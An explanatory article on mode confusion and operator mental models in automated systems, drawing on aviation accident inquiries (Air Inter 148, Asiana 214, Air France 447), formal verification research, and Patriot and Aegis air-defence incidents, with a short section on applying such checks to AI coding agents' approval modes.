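# How interface design makes operators misunderstand AI systems: settings, displays and the consequences for safety

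## What is a mismatch between a system and its operator?

An automated system does part of a job that a person would otherwise do, such as flying a descent, picking out a target or matching a face to a photograph. Most people who run such systems did not build them and cannot look inside them. They know only the controls they can set and the outputs they see, and if those give them a wrong idea of what the system is doing, they may act on it. Aviation has an unusually detailed record of how this happens, because investigators examine accidents closely and publish what they find. The same problem arises with driver assistance, medical alerts, chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user).

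### Terms

The international standard ISO 9241-110:2020 defines the interface as all the components of a system that "provide information and controls for the user to accomplish specific tasks" (quoted in Puscas, 2022, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research). These components include a knob, the label under it, a warning light, a text box and a confidence score beside an answer.

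The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system while it works. Some AI companies also use "operator" for a firm that builds a product on their model, but "deployer" is a less confusing name for such a firm. Configurability is how much of a system's behaviour its users can change through settings, rules or written instructions. A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. A mode is a state of the system that determines what an input or display means. For example, turning on caps lock makes the same key type a capital letter instead of a lowercase one.

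A mental model is a person's picture of what a system does and how it works, used to predict the system's behaviour. It may describe which action brings which result (a functional model) or how the parts produce that result (a structural model). Both kinds leave things out. Baxter, Besnard and Riley, in *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit*, point out that a modern cockpit has more variables than two pilots can check while also flying. Pilots therefore learn which few readings normally reveal the state of the aircraft, and watch those. This works well in normal conditions, but in abnormal ones the pilots are relying on a model that covers only the situations they have already met.

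Baxter and his co-authors use "cognitive mismatch" for a disparity between the operator's mental model and how the system is actually working. They classify mismatches by whether they are real or the pilot only thinks something is wrong, and by whether the pilot detects them. An undetected real mismatch is the dangerous kind, because nothing prompts anyone to act. Other researchers have defined cognitive mismatch formally enough for a computer to check. In a wider sense, "mismatch" also includes the difference between how designers meant people to use a system and how people do use it.

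### Norman's two gulfs

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave the standard account of the gaps between a person and a machine in a 1986 chapter, "Cognitive Engineering". The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person intends and what the controls make possible. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system does and how the person reads it. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, by Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, uses both gulfs to explain why some interfaces feel direct. *Norman's Interaction Theory*, a Michigan Tech course page, divides evaluation into perceiving the system's state, interpreting it, and comparing it with the goal. A person can go wrong at any of these steps, by missing a light, misreading it, or reading it correctly but failing to notice that the system's state is not the one they wanted.

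The gulf of execution can remain even when the control is visible. For *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight artists and hobbyists who had just tried Leonardo AI, an image generator with a setting named "creativity strength", which controls how far the result departs from the picture the user supplies. One participant said it would help a good deal to know what the setting represented. Another did not understand half the terms on the screen and typed in the box that looked meant for typing. The paper observes that newer controls give users more ways to change a result without giving them a better idea of how the system treats their input. This matters well beyond image tools, although the study was small and an odd picture harms nobody.

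### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in darkness and cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The autopilot was flying the aircraft. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the descent began at the correct distance from the airport, but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the published approach's rate of about 800. The aircraft hit the ground just under a minute later.

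The pilots set the descent with a single knob, and a single window displayed the number they chose. That number was an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode, but a rate in hundreds of feet per minute in vertical speed mode. The captain had briefed the approach as a slope of 3.3 degrees. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that the window would have shown "-3.3" for that angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

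The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. A ground speed of 145 knots is about 14,700 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so the aircraft should descend at roughly 850 feet per minute. Entering the same two digits in the other mode commands a descent nearly four times as fast. The aircraft was on a path of about 11 degrees when it struck the mountain.

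The Commission of Investigation considered that several features of the panel made the two easy to confuse. The digits were three times the size of the letters showing the mode, and a pilot could read the letters only from directly in front of the window. The button that changed the mode was in the middle of the panel, some way from the knob, while an identical button right beside the knob showed altitude in metres. Airbus taught crews to check every selection on the main flight display, but that display did not show the target for vertical speed or angle, so crews could not check it there.

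The Commission of Investigation could not establish any explanation with certainty, including that the crew mixed up the modes. It rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the crew believed that angle mode was active, because the captain had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button. In the other, the captain knew that he was in vertical speed mode and dialled "33" anyway, from memory of his briefing. The Commission considered a fault in the autopilot panel possible but very improbable. Its frequency estimates fit that ranking. It estimated that mode errors that crews fail to notice for some time occur around once in 100,000 flying hours, and that the known fault that corrupted a selected value occurs around once in a million. The FAA summary calls the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the French wording.

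The inquiry concluded that the panel's design could have contributed to the error, but it did not blame the panel alone. It could not show that the layout by itself caused the error or kept the crew from noticing it. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. They spoke little and skipped required call-outs. A late change of approach had suddenly added to their work, mostly in lining up with the runway, and neither was watching the vertical path.

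### Four false beliefs

The competing explanations are useful because each identifies a different operator error. If the captain thought he was in angle mode, his action would have been correct in that mode, but he was wrong about the system's current state. Acting on such a false belief is called mode confusion.

If instead he knew the mode and dialled the number from his briefing, his false belief was about the effect of a setting. The Commission of Investigation describes this as choosing "a dimensionless number", meaning that he entered 33 without considering its unit. The wrong-button version also begins with a false belief of this kind, because a pilot who presses the metres button expecting a new mode is mistaken about what the button does. The pilot is then also mistaken about the state of the autopilot, so one slip can produce several false beliefs in a row.

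Operators can also misread what an output means. A window that reads 33 looks right to anyone expecting 3.3, and the inquiry judged the error almost undetectable from the displayed value. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot, was centred. Pilots take centred bars to mean that all is well, but here they showed only that the aircraft was following its target. About 40 seconds before impact, the vertical speed reading should have turned amber. About 12 seconds later, the captain noticed that the airspeed was rising, a symptom of the steep descent, but he treated it as a speed problem and extended the airbrakes. The inquiry thought it possible that neither pilot had ever seen the amber warning before, even in training.

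It is harder to show that this crew held a false belief about the system's abilities, because nobody knows what they expected the autopilot to do about a dangerous descent. The autopilot did have a limited safeguard. At that flap setting, it would have left vertical speed mode at 204 knots, but the aircraft had reached only about 192. The safeguard was based on airspeed and ignored terrain, so a pilot who expected the autopilot to prevent a descent into a hill would have been wrong.

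These beliefs call for different fixes. The Commission of Investigation, in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), asked for the target value on the main flight display and for unambiguous units in the window. It also asked for a clearer difference between the symbols for the two modes, because it worried that a crew glancing at them could take in "a wrong mental picture" of the automation. The FAA reports that the window now shows "-3300" for a descent at that rate. This helps a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind or has dialled a number without its unit, but not one who overestimates what the autopilot can do.

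### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of automation research provides terms for the wider sense of mismatch, between intended and actual use. They define use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, commonly because of frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad habit may result from a designer's or manager's decision.

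Air Inter 148 involved some misuse and some disuse. The crew almost stopped checking the vertical path once the descent had begun, which is misuse. The disuse occurred years earlier, at the company level. Air Inter's A320s had no working ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft approaches the ground too fast. The airline had taken part in trials in the 1970s that produced many false alarms, and French rules did not require the system. The FAA notes that by 1992 Air Inter had begun buying it for the A320s but had not started installing it.

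In the inquiry's simulation, the first useful alarm came 18 seconds before impact. An average crew needs about 6 seconds to react and the aircraft about 7 more to stop descending, so in theory there was enough time. The Commission of Investigation thought a crew would very likely respond if the airline had trained its pilots to react to every alarm and had eliminated false alarms on the route. But it thought a response extremely unlikely if the pilots had just heard the false alarms that an older version of the equipment was known to give on that approach.

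The airline, Air Inter, had also set the A320 to call out its height above the ground from 200 feet down, although the aircraft could start the calls at 400 feet. A call at 400 feet would have come only three or four seconds before the crash, too late to help. But as with this setting, the people who configure a system are often not the people who operate it.

Whether the autopilot panel counts as abuse is debatable. Mode errors of this kind were frequent in A320 training, which should have been a warning. But the inquiry recorded that the authorities had put particular effort into evaluating the cockpit before certifying it, so "without due regard" seems too harsh. Prosecutors later brought charges over the design, and Flight International reported that Bernard Ziegler, a former chief engineer at Airbus, was acquitted.

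### Automation bias

Misuse overlaps with automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. Kahn and her co-authors argue that a gap between what people think a technology can do and what it can do causes automation bias or makes it worse. Mismatch can therefore cause over-reliance, but each also occurs without the other.

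A person can understand a system and still rely on it too much. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote that while using the company's Autopilot driver assistance he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". He knew how he was supposed to use the system, and more information about it might not have changed what he did.

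In a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, the pilots of an Airbus A300 fought the automation rather than deferring to it, without understanding how it would respond. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. According to Baxter and colleagues, the first officer mistakenly engaged the mode that makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. The captain noticed within five seconds and called for him to disengage it, but the mode stayed on. The crew then pushed against the climb when they could have switched the mode off, and the captain expressed puzzlement at what the aircraft was doing.

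At Strasbourg the two problems probably made each other worse. The captain was wary of the A320. He had put off moving to it as long as he could, and an unexplained steep descent the month before had shaken him. Yet the Commission of Investigation inferred that he had almost total confidence in the basic autopilot modes, which resembled those he knew from older aircraft. A person can be nervous about a machine in general while hardly checking one part of it. The inquiry did not fault his trust, because nobody can fly an aircraft without assuming that it will behave as expected between checks. A pilot with too little confidence checks everything and runs out of attention. How long a pilot can safely leave a function unchecked depends on whether the pilot is right about what it has been set to do.

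## How do operators lose track of what a system is doing, and can this be predicted?

At Strasbourg the autopilot stayed in one mode throughout the descent, but many automated systems change modes without a command. An operator can therefore remember every button press correctly and still be wrong about the mode. The best evidence on how this happens comes from airline pilots.

### Pilots and the flight management system

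A flight management system is the computer that flies an airliner along a planned route. On the Boeing 737-300, pilots type the route, with speeds and altitudes, into a keyboard unit whose small screen shows one page of data at a time. They make changes at short notice with knobs and mode buttons on a separate panel. Abbreviations on the main attitude display show which modes are active. Some mode changes follow a button press, but others happen when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a chosen altitude, or when its speed approaches a limit.

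Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report several studies of how pilots use this system. For a survey first published in 1992, they wrote to 887 pilots at one airline to ask about specific occasions when the system had surprised them. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for about 940 hours on average.

Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most of these involved vertical speed mode, in which the pilot chooses a rate of climb or descent. If the chosen rate is too steep for the aircraft to keep its airspeed within the target range, the system switches to another mode that protects the airspeed. The rate of climb or descent can then change dramatically without any action by the pilot.

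Other surprises began with the pilots' own entries. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off 2,000 feet lower than planned, and the crew did not update the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where its descent should have begun, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. In a simpler case, a new speed entered on the cruise page did not carry over to the descent page, so an aircraft that had slowed down in cruise could speed up at the start of its descent, when the pilot expected the opposite.

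In ten reports, pilots complained that some tasks had an overwhelming number of possible methods, which they had to learn and then choose between in flight. Sarter and Woods found that pilots coped by sticking to a few familiar methods. As a result, a pilot may not recognise what a colleague has set up using a different one.

Only about 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and they chose which incidents to describe, so their reports show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. Sarter and Woods therefore studied the same problems in an experiment, published in 1994. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor sat in the other seat, and the researchers asked questions when the pilots were not busy.

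Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had difficulty with seven other tasks, most of which required them to predict a mode or explain how a function worked. One question was how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, drives the throttles towards take-off power, and if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling the throttles back, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who did mention it did not know what it was for.

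The pilots also had trouble leaving a mode. Once the aircraft is following the radio beams that lead to the runway, pilots can cancel approach mode in only three ways. Three pilots knew all of them and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. Later the researchers switched off the beam that gives vertical guidance, and its indications vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

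Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots could not say what the system would do if they demanded too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the subject of so many reports in the survey. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can work around the parts of the system they do not understand, which leaves them little reason to learn more. The experiment measured what pilots could explain and predict, not how often they would crash, and most flights never require the knowledge it tested.

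### Why pilots miss changes they did not command

A pilot who presses a button has a reason to look for its effect. When a change is automatic, the pilot has no such prompt and must either notice it on the display or predict it from knowledge of the system, and both are difficult. The indication may be only a few letters, which the pilot may have to combine with a target on the panel and another on a hidden page of the keyboard unit. Sarter and Woods point out that such weak feedback makes pilots rely more on memory and on their mental models, which the experiment had shown to be incomplete.

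Mode changes are harder to track because they are most common during climb and descent, when pilots also have to talk to air traffic control, configure the aircraft and watch for traffic. The researcher Earl Wiener called technology "clumsy automation" if it helps most when there is little to do and adds work when there is already too much.

Where pilots look only partly explains how they lose track of the automation. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues as evidence that pilots can look at an indication without understanding it. In the study, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew for an hour in a full simulator while the researchers recorded their eye movements and tested their knowledge of the automation. The pilots checked basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode indications.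 They often did not verify the modes they had selected or notice automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at the mode indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

Pilots sensibly watch speed and altitude closely, because the aircraft's safety depends on them. But a wrong mode may not affect either at first, so by the time the speed looks wrong, the mode may have been wrong for a while. A larger or brighter mode indicator would help pilots who do not look at it, but would do little for those who read it and do not know what the aircraft will do in that mode.

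### Asiana 214 and Air France 447

A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20 per cent of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. The crews were unaware of the active mode or unfamiliar with the system. Both problems contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214.

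On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall at San Francisco International Airport in good visibility. Three of the 307 people on board died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the aircraft was well above the correct path when it was five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, wanted to descend faster and selected the "flight level change speed" mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

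The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This would make sense to anyone trying to stop a climb, but it also changed the autothrottle to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended with its engines at idle and nothing maintaining its speed. Neither he, the instructor beside him nor the third pilot watching from behind noticed the mode change. The name may not have helped, since a pilot could easily think it meant the autothrottle was holding the speed.

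The crew had already missed one chance to catch the problem. *Operational Factors*, a set of NTSB slides for the board's meeting on the accident, notes that the pilot selected flight level change just before the instructor set the flaps, without making the callout the airline required. The NTSB thought the instructor was probably focused on the flaps and so did not know the mode was active.

At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but it was slowing rapidly. The thrust levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. Asiana's rules called for abandoning an approach in that condition. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could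 no longer do so.

Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors (the systems that display steering guidance) for visual approaches, then turning the instructor's side back on. The instructor followed this loosely, and the two switches were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed and kept it at 137 knots. A pilot would be unlikely to guess that the order of these two switches determined whether the engines would respond to a falling speed.

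The aircraft also had a low-speed warning, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, where the danger is a stall. The NTSB concluded that an alert for the approach might need to account for height and engine response time as well as speed.

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who mismanaged the descent, monitored the speed poorly and abandoned the approach too late. But it also found that the pilot's "faulty mental model" led him to switch off speed control unintentionally. It listed the automation's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, as a contributing factor. Asiana put more of the blame on the design. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the airline argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that US and European regulators had warned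 Boeing about the problem. Asiana had an obvious interest in this argument, but part of it has independent support. According to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014), 777 pilots knew the combination well enough to call it the "FLCH trap", after the label for flight level change, which suggests that the misunderstanding was not unique to this pilot.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled over the Atlantic and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and the flight controls had changed to a mode without the normal protection against stalling. The crew received many fault messages and warning sounds, but no message plainly indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. The stall warning sounded for almost a minute and then stopped,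 which would normally mean that the aircraft was flying safely. The aircraft was still stalled, but its measured speed had fallen below 60 knots, and the computers reject the readings behind the warning below that speed. When a pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, those readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew had never identified the stall.

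### Checking a design for surprises

A designer could look for such ambiguities before anyone flies the aircraft. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann describe a way to do this by comparing what the machine does with what its display and manual would lead a user to expect.

The machine model lists every state the machine can be in, every event that can occur in each state, and the state each event leads to. Some events are user actions, and others are automatic. The display shows less detail than the machine model contains, so several machine states may look the same to the user. The user model also lists states and events, but as a user would understand them from the manual, the training and the display. The analyst then decides which machine states the user has to tell apart to do the job.

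Consider an invented pump with one button and one lamp. It has three states, and each press moves it to the next.

| State | Lamp | State after a press | Lamp after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Dark | Standby | Dark |
| Standby | Dark | Running | Lit |
| Running | Lit | Off | Dark |

If the lamp is dark, the pump may be off or in standby. Pressing the button once leaves the lamp dark if the pump was off, but lights it if the pump was in standby. An operator who goes by the lamp alone therefore cannot predict what the button will do. Paying more attention to the lamp would not help, because it looks the same in both states.

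Let *d*(*s*) be the display in state *s*, and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when event *a* occurs in state *s*. The current display is enough to predict the next one if, for any two states *s* and *t* with *d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*), and for every event *a* that can occur, *d*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) = *d*(*f*(*t*, *a*)). The pump fails this test when *s* is off, *t* is standby and *a* is a button press. A display can hide differences between states without being faulty, since one that showed everything would be unusable. The pump's lamp is inadequate only for someone deciding whether to press the button, and is enough for someone who just needs to know whether the pump is running now.

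To find such problems in a larger system, the analyst runs the machine model and the user model together. Suppose the pump's manual describes the button as a switch, so that one press starts the pump and the next stops it. Both models begin with the pump stopped, but after one press the machine is in standby while the user model shows the pump running. Degani and Heymann call this combination an error state, meaning that the user model doesn't match the machine's actual condition. A computer can follow every possible sequence of events from the starting point and list all the error states it reaches.

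If a better manual explained that the first press only puts the pump in standby, the operator could keep track of the mode by remembering the last press. Memory is not enough, however, if the pump also makes uncommanded mode changes. Suppose a timer switches the pump from standby to off after ten minutes, with no change in the lamp. An operator who remembers putting the pump in standby, but does not know about the timer, will press once and expect it to run, but the press will only return it to standby.

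The comparison can reveal two other problems. In a restricting state, the machine allows an action that is missing from the user model, so the user may not know about a useful option or may trigger it by accident. A counterpart in the simulator study by Sarter and Woods is a pilot who knew no way to cancel approach mode, although the aircraft had one. In an augmenting state, the user model includes an action that the machine does not allow. The counterpart in the same study is a pilot who wrongly expected a second press of the button to cancel the mode.

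In the 1994 crash at Nagoya, the effect of the crew's action also depended on conditions, in this case the aircraft's height. The crew pushed against the control column while the automation raised the nose. Baxter and colleagues explain that enough force on the column would normally have disconnected the autopilot, but that this function was inhibited below 1,500 feet. The altimeter showed the height, but a pilot also had to know the rule and remember it during the struggle.

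### The autopilot that forgot its altitude

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied a similar approach to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control had cleared the crew involved to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude. This armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which ends a climb at the chosen height.

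As an aircraft nears its target altitude, this autopilot switches by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarms the capture function because levelling has begun. In the simulator, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel a tenth of a second after this switch. That put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with capture disarmed, so nothing limited the climb. The only sign of the danger was that the letters ALT disappeared from a small window. The captain watched the aircraft pass 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute and remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," although capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where it might have met another aircraft in real traffic.

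Rushby described the autopilot by its current climb mode and whether capture was armed. The mental model was simpler: once the pilot arms capture, it stays on until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot turns it off. Rushby then used model checking, in which a program explores every state a described system can reach, to look for any sequence of events after which the two descriptions differed on whether the aircraft would stop at the target altitude. In 0.24 seconds, the program found the same sequence that had occurred in the simulator, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

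Rushby needed three changes to make the design and the mental model agree. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the same flaw by examining a formal description by hand, and had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby made that change, but the program then found that if the pilot asked the autopilot to hold the current height on the way up, the repaired design cancelled capture, while capture stayed on in the mental model. After Rushby changed that, the program found that a second press of the capture button during levelling-off turned capture off in both descriptions, but the aircraft went on levelling off. With the button disabled during that phase, the descriptions agreed in all seven states the system could reach.

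Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other aims of the design. Each repair took only minutes to check, which is useful because a designer who tests changes with pilots in a simulator can try only a few sequences of events and might miss this one, which depended on a tenth of a second.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly reversed the pilot's belief about capture. This produced many disagreements. Rushby then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and a rule that the pilot checked it before each action. With these changes, none of the pilot's actions had an unexpected result. So a well-chosen indicator can make up for poor memory if the operator looks at it every time, which the pilots in the eye-tracking study often did not do.

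### How far the method reaches

These checks depend on the user model that the analyst supplies. Rushby used a plausible one, without claiming that any particular pilot held it or that the model of the autopilot matched a real MD-88 in every detail. The checks are still useful because their aim is to find designs that invite errors. If a design surprises someone who follows the training material faithfully, it needs attention whatever individual pilots believe. But if a check finds no problems, that shows only that the design agrees with the one user model tested.

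The method also takes little account of attention. It treats two indications as different if they differ at all, however similar they look. At San Francisco the autothrottle display did change to HOLD, so a model of a pilot who read and understood every indication would have revealed no problem. Modelling a pilot who believed that the autothrottle always protects the speed would have revealed the error, but the analyst has to think of that model, perhaps by listening to pilots who talk about a trap. Rushby acknowledges that the approach covers only a small part of human thinking, and leaves out excessive demands on attention and difficulty in recalling the right mental model.

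Researchers have tried to fill some of these gaps. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) reviews ways to check for combinations of system conditions and human actions that could lead to failure. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search of model checking with a simulation of pilot and aircraft over time. Baxter and colleagues describe experimental assistants that infer during the flight what the crew is trying to do and flag actions that do not fit. In simulator trials, one of them detected every pilot error and identified the crew's intentions correctly 94 per cent of the time. Even so, an alert alone would not have saved the aircraft at Nagoya, because the captain had already noticed the wrong mode.

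For AI systems, the main obstacle is the machine model. An engineer can describe an autopilot's rules as a manageable set of states, and model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states. A language model has no comparable description for an analyst to check a user's expectations against. Its next output can depend on every word of a long conversation, and nobody can list in advance which changes in wording will change its behaviour.

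By contrast, the product around the language model has ordinary software states that an analyst can list. A coding agent may have one mode in which it asks before running each command and another in which it runs some commands without asking. It may also store the user's approval of a type of command from earlier in the session. If the screen looks the same whether or not that approval is still in force, the agent has the same fault as the pump. The same request could lead to a question one time and immediate action another, and the user could not tell from the screen which would happen.

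Such a check could work without predicting what the language model will do. Rushby's description of the autopilot allowed some events to occur in any order, including physically impossible ones. A design that is free of surprises under those loose assumptions is also free of them under realistic ones. An analyst could likewise assume that the language model may request any action at any time, and check only what the surrounding software does with the request. This could establish that the agent never deletes a file without asking when the user's settings appear to require it to ask. It could not establish which files the agent will ask to delete or whether the user will read the question before agreeing.

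## What happened when air-defence crews could choose how much the system decides?

The US Navy's Aegis protects ships from aircraft and missiles, and the US Army's Patriot does the same for forces on land. Both can fire without a command from a person, and crews can choose how many decisions to leave to the system. The settings fit on a page, but crews have still misjudged what a combination of them would do. Crews using each system have also shot down aircraft that were no threat.

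### What each setting leaves to the crew

An air-defence radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". Before anyone fires, the crew or the system must classify the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. One clue is the reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Kahn and colleagues compare the settings that let each system make such decisions. The Navy calls the preset rules in Aegis "doctrines". The "SM" in one doctrine's name stands for Standard Missile, the weapon Aegis fires.

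| Aegis | Patriot | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Gives each track an identity, based on its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions |
| IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification mode | Checks the identities and decides which tracks are threats |
| Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Decides whether to fire at the threats the system picks out |
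| Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Stops the system if it is about to fire at the wrong target |

The clearest difference between the two systems is in how they automate identification. Patriot has one mode for the whole job, while an Aegis crew can activate three rules separately or together. The IFF doctrine sends queries to tracks in a chosen area. The identification doctrine assigns an identity based on a track's location, speed, course and IFF reply. The drop-track doctrine removes tracks from the display if they meet set criteria for false tracks, such as clutter from bad weather. A crew can therefore let Aegis send the queries and still judge the replies itself.

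Finer settings also give the crew more to remember. With the drop-track doctrine on, part of the screen may be empty because the system has cleared it, and a crew that forgot this could mistake it for empty sky. Kahn and her co-authors report no accident of this kind.

Kahn and her co-authors treat the two automatic firing modes as much the same, but the modes may differ more than the table suggests. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot, much of it as an Army psychologist. He calls its automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", because operators have few points at which they can influence the system's decisions once the mode is on. The comparison by Kahn and her co-authors cannot settle this, because its description of Patriot's modes comes from a 1987 Army manual, and the Army began a series of upgrades to the system the following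 year.

### How automatic mode became Patriot's default

According to Hawley, Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a high tolerance for mistakes made sense. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace and is much more likely to misidentify objects. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

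This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the response. There were anecdotal reports that Patriot had come close to firing on friendly forces, but it never did, and the Army was very pleased with the system. In 1992 Hawley reviewed research on people and automation and urged Patriot's developers and trainers to be careful with automatic mode, without success. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

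Over the same period, the Army cut Patriot crews' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Training concentrated on getting crews certified for duty, and the Army judged them by whether they carried out set procedures correctly. The Army's board of inquiry later criticised this emphasis on "rote drills". Crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system without question, which made automation bias likely.

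Hawley supports keeping automatic mode for attacks by many ballistic missiles at once, when a crew that insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed. He objects to the Army making it the normal way to operate without preparing crews to supervise it.

### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Kahn and her co-authors count a third friendly-fire incident, in which a Patriot battery was attacked after being mistaken for an enemy missile system. Hawley counts only the two in which Patriot units fired.

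The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Such a missile would have threatened the battery itself, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Puscas adds that Patriot's displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire. They did not take Patriot out of automatic mode. Instead they had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The effect of that last step depended on a different setting:

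| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic | Patriot cannot fire | Patriot waits for a person to authorise the shot |
| Automatic | Patriot cannot fire | Patriot fires unless a person stops it |

Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, which is all the order would have done in semiautomatic mode. But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target. There was no ballistic missile there, and the seeker found the F-18 instead.

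This was mode confusion, the error suspected at Strasbourg. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. The new safeguard of keeping launchers on standby had made the mistake easier, because the order to move them to ready now removed the last barrier to an automatic shot but still sounded like a preparatory step. The officer was also at a different post from the crews whose equipment was in automatic mode.

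The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had fired at an aircraft.

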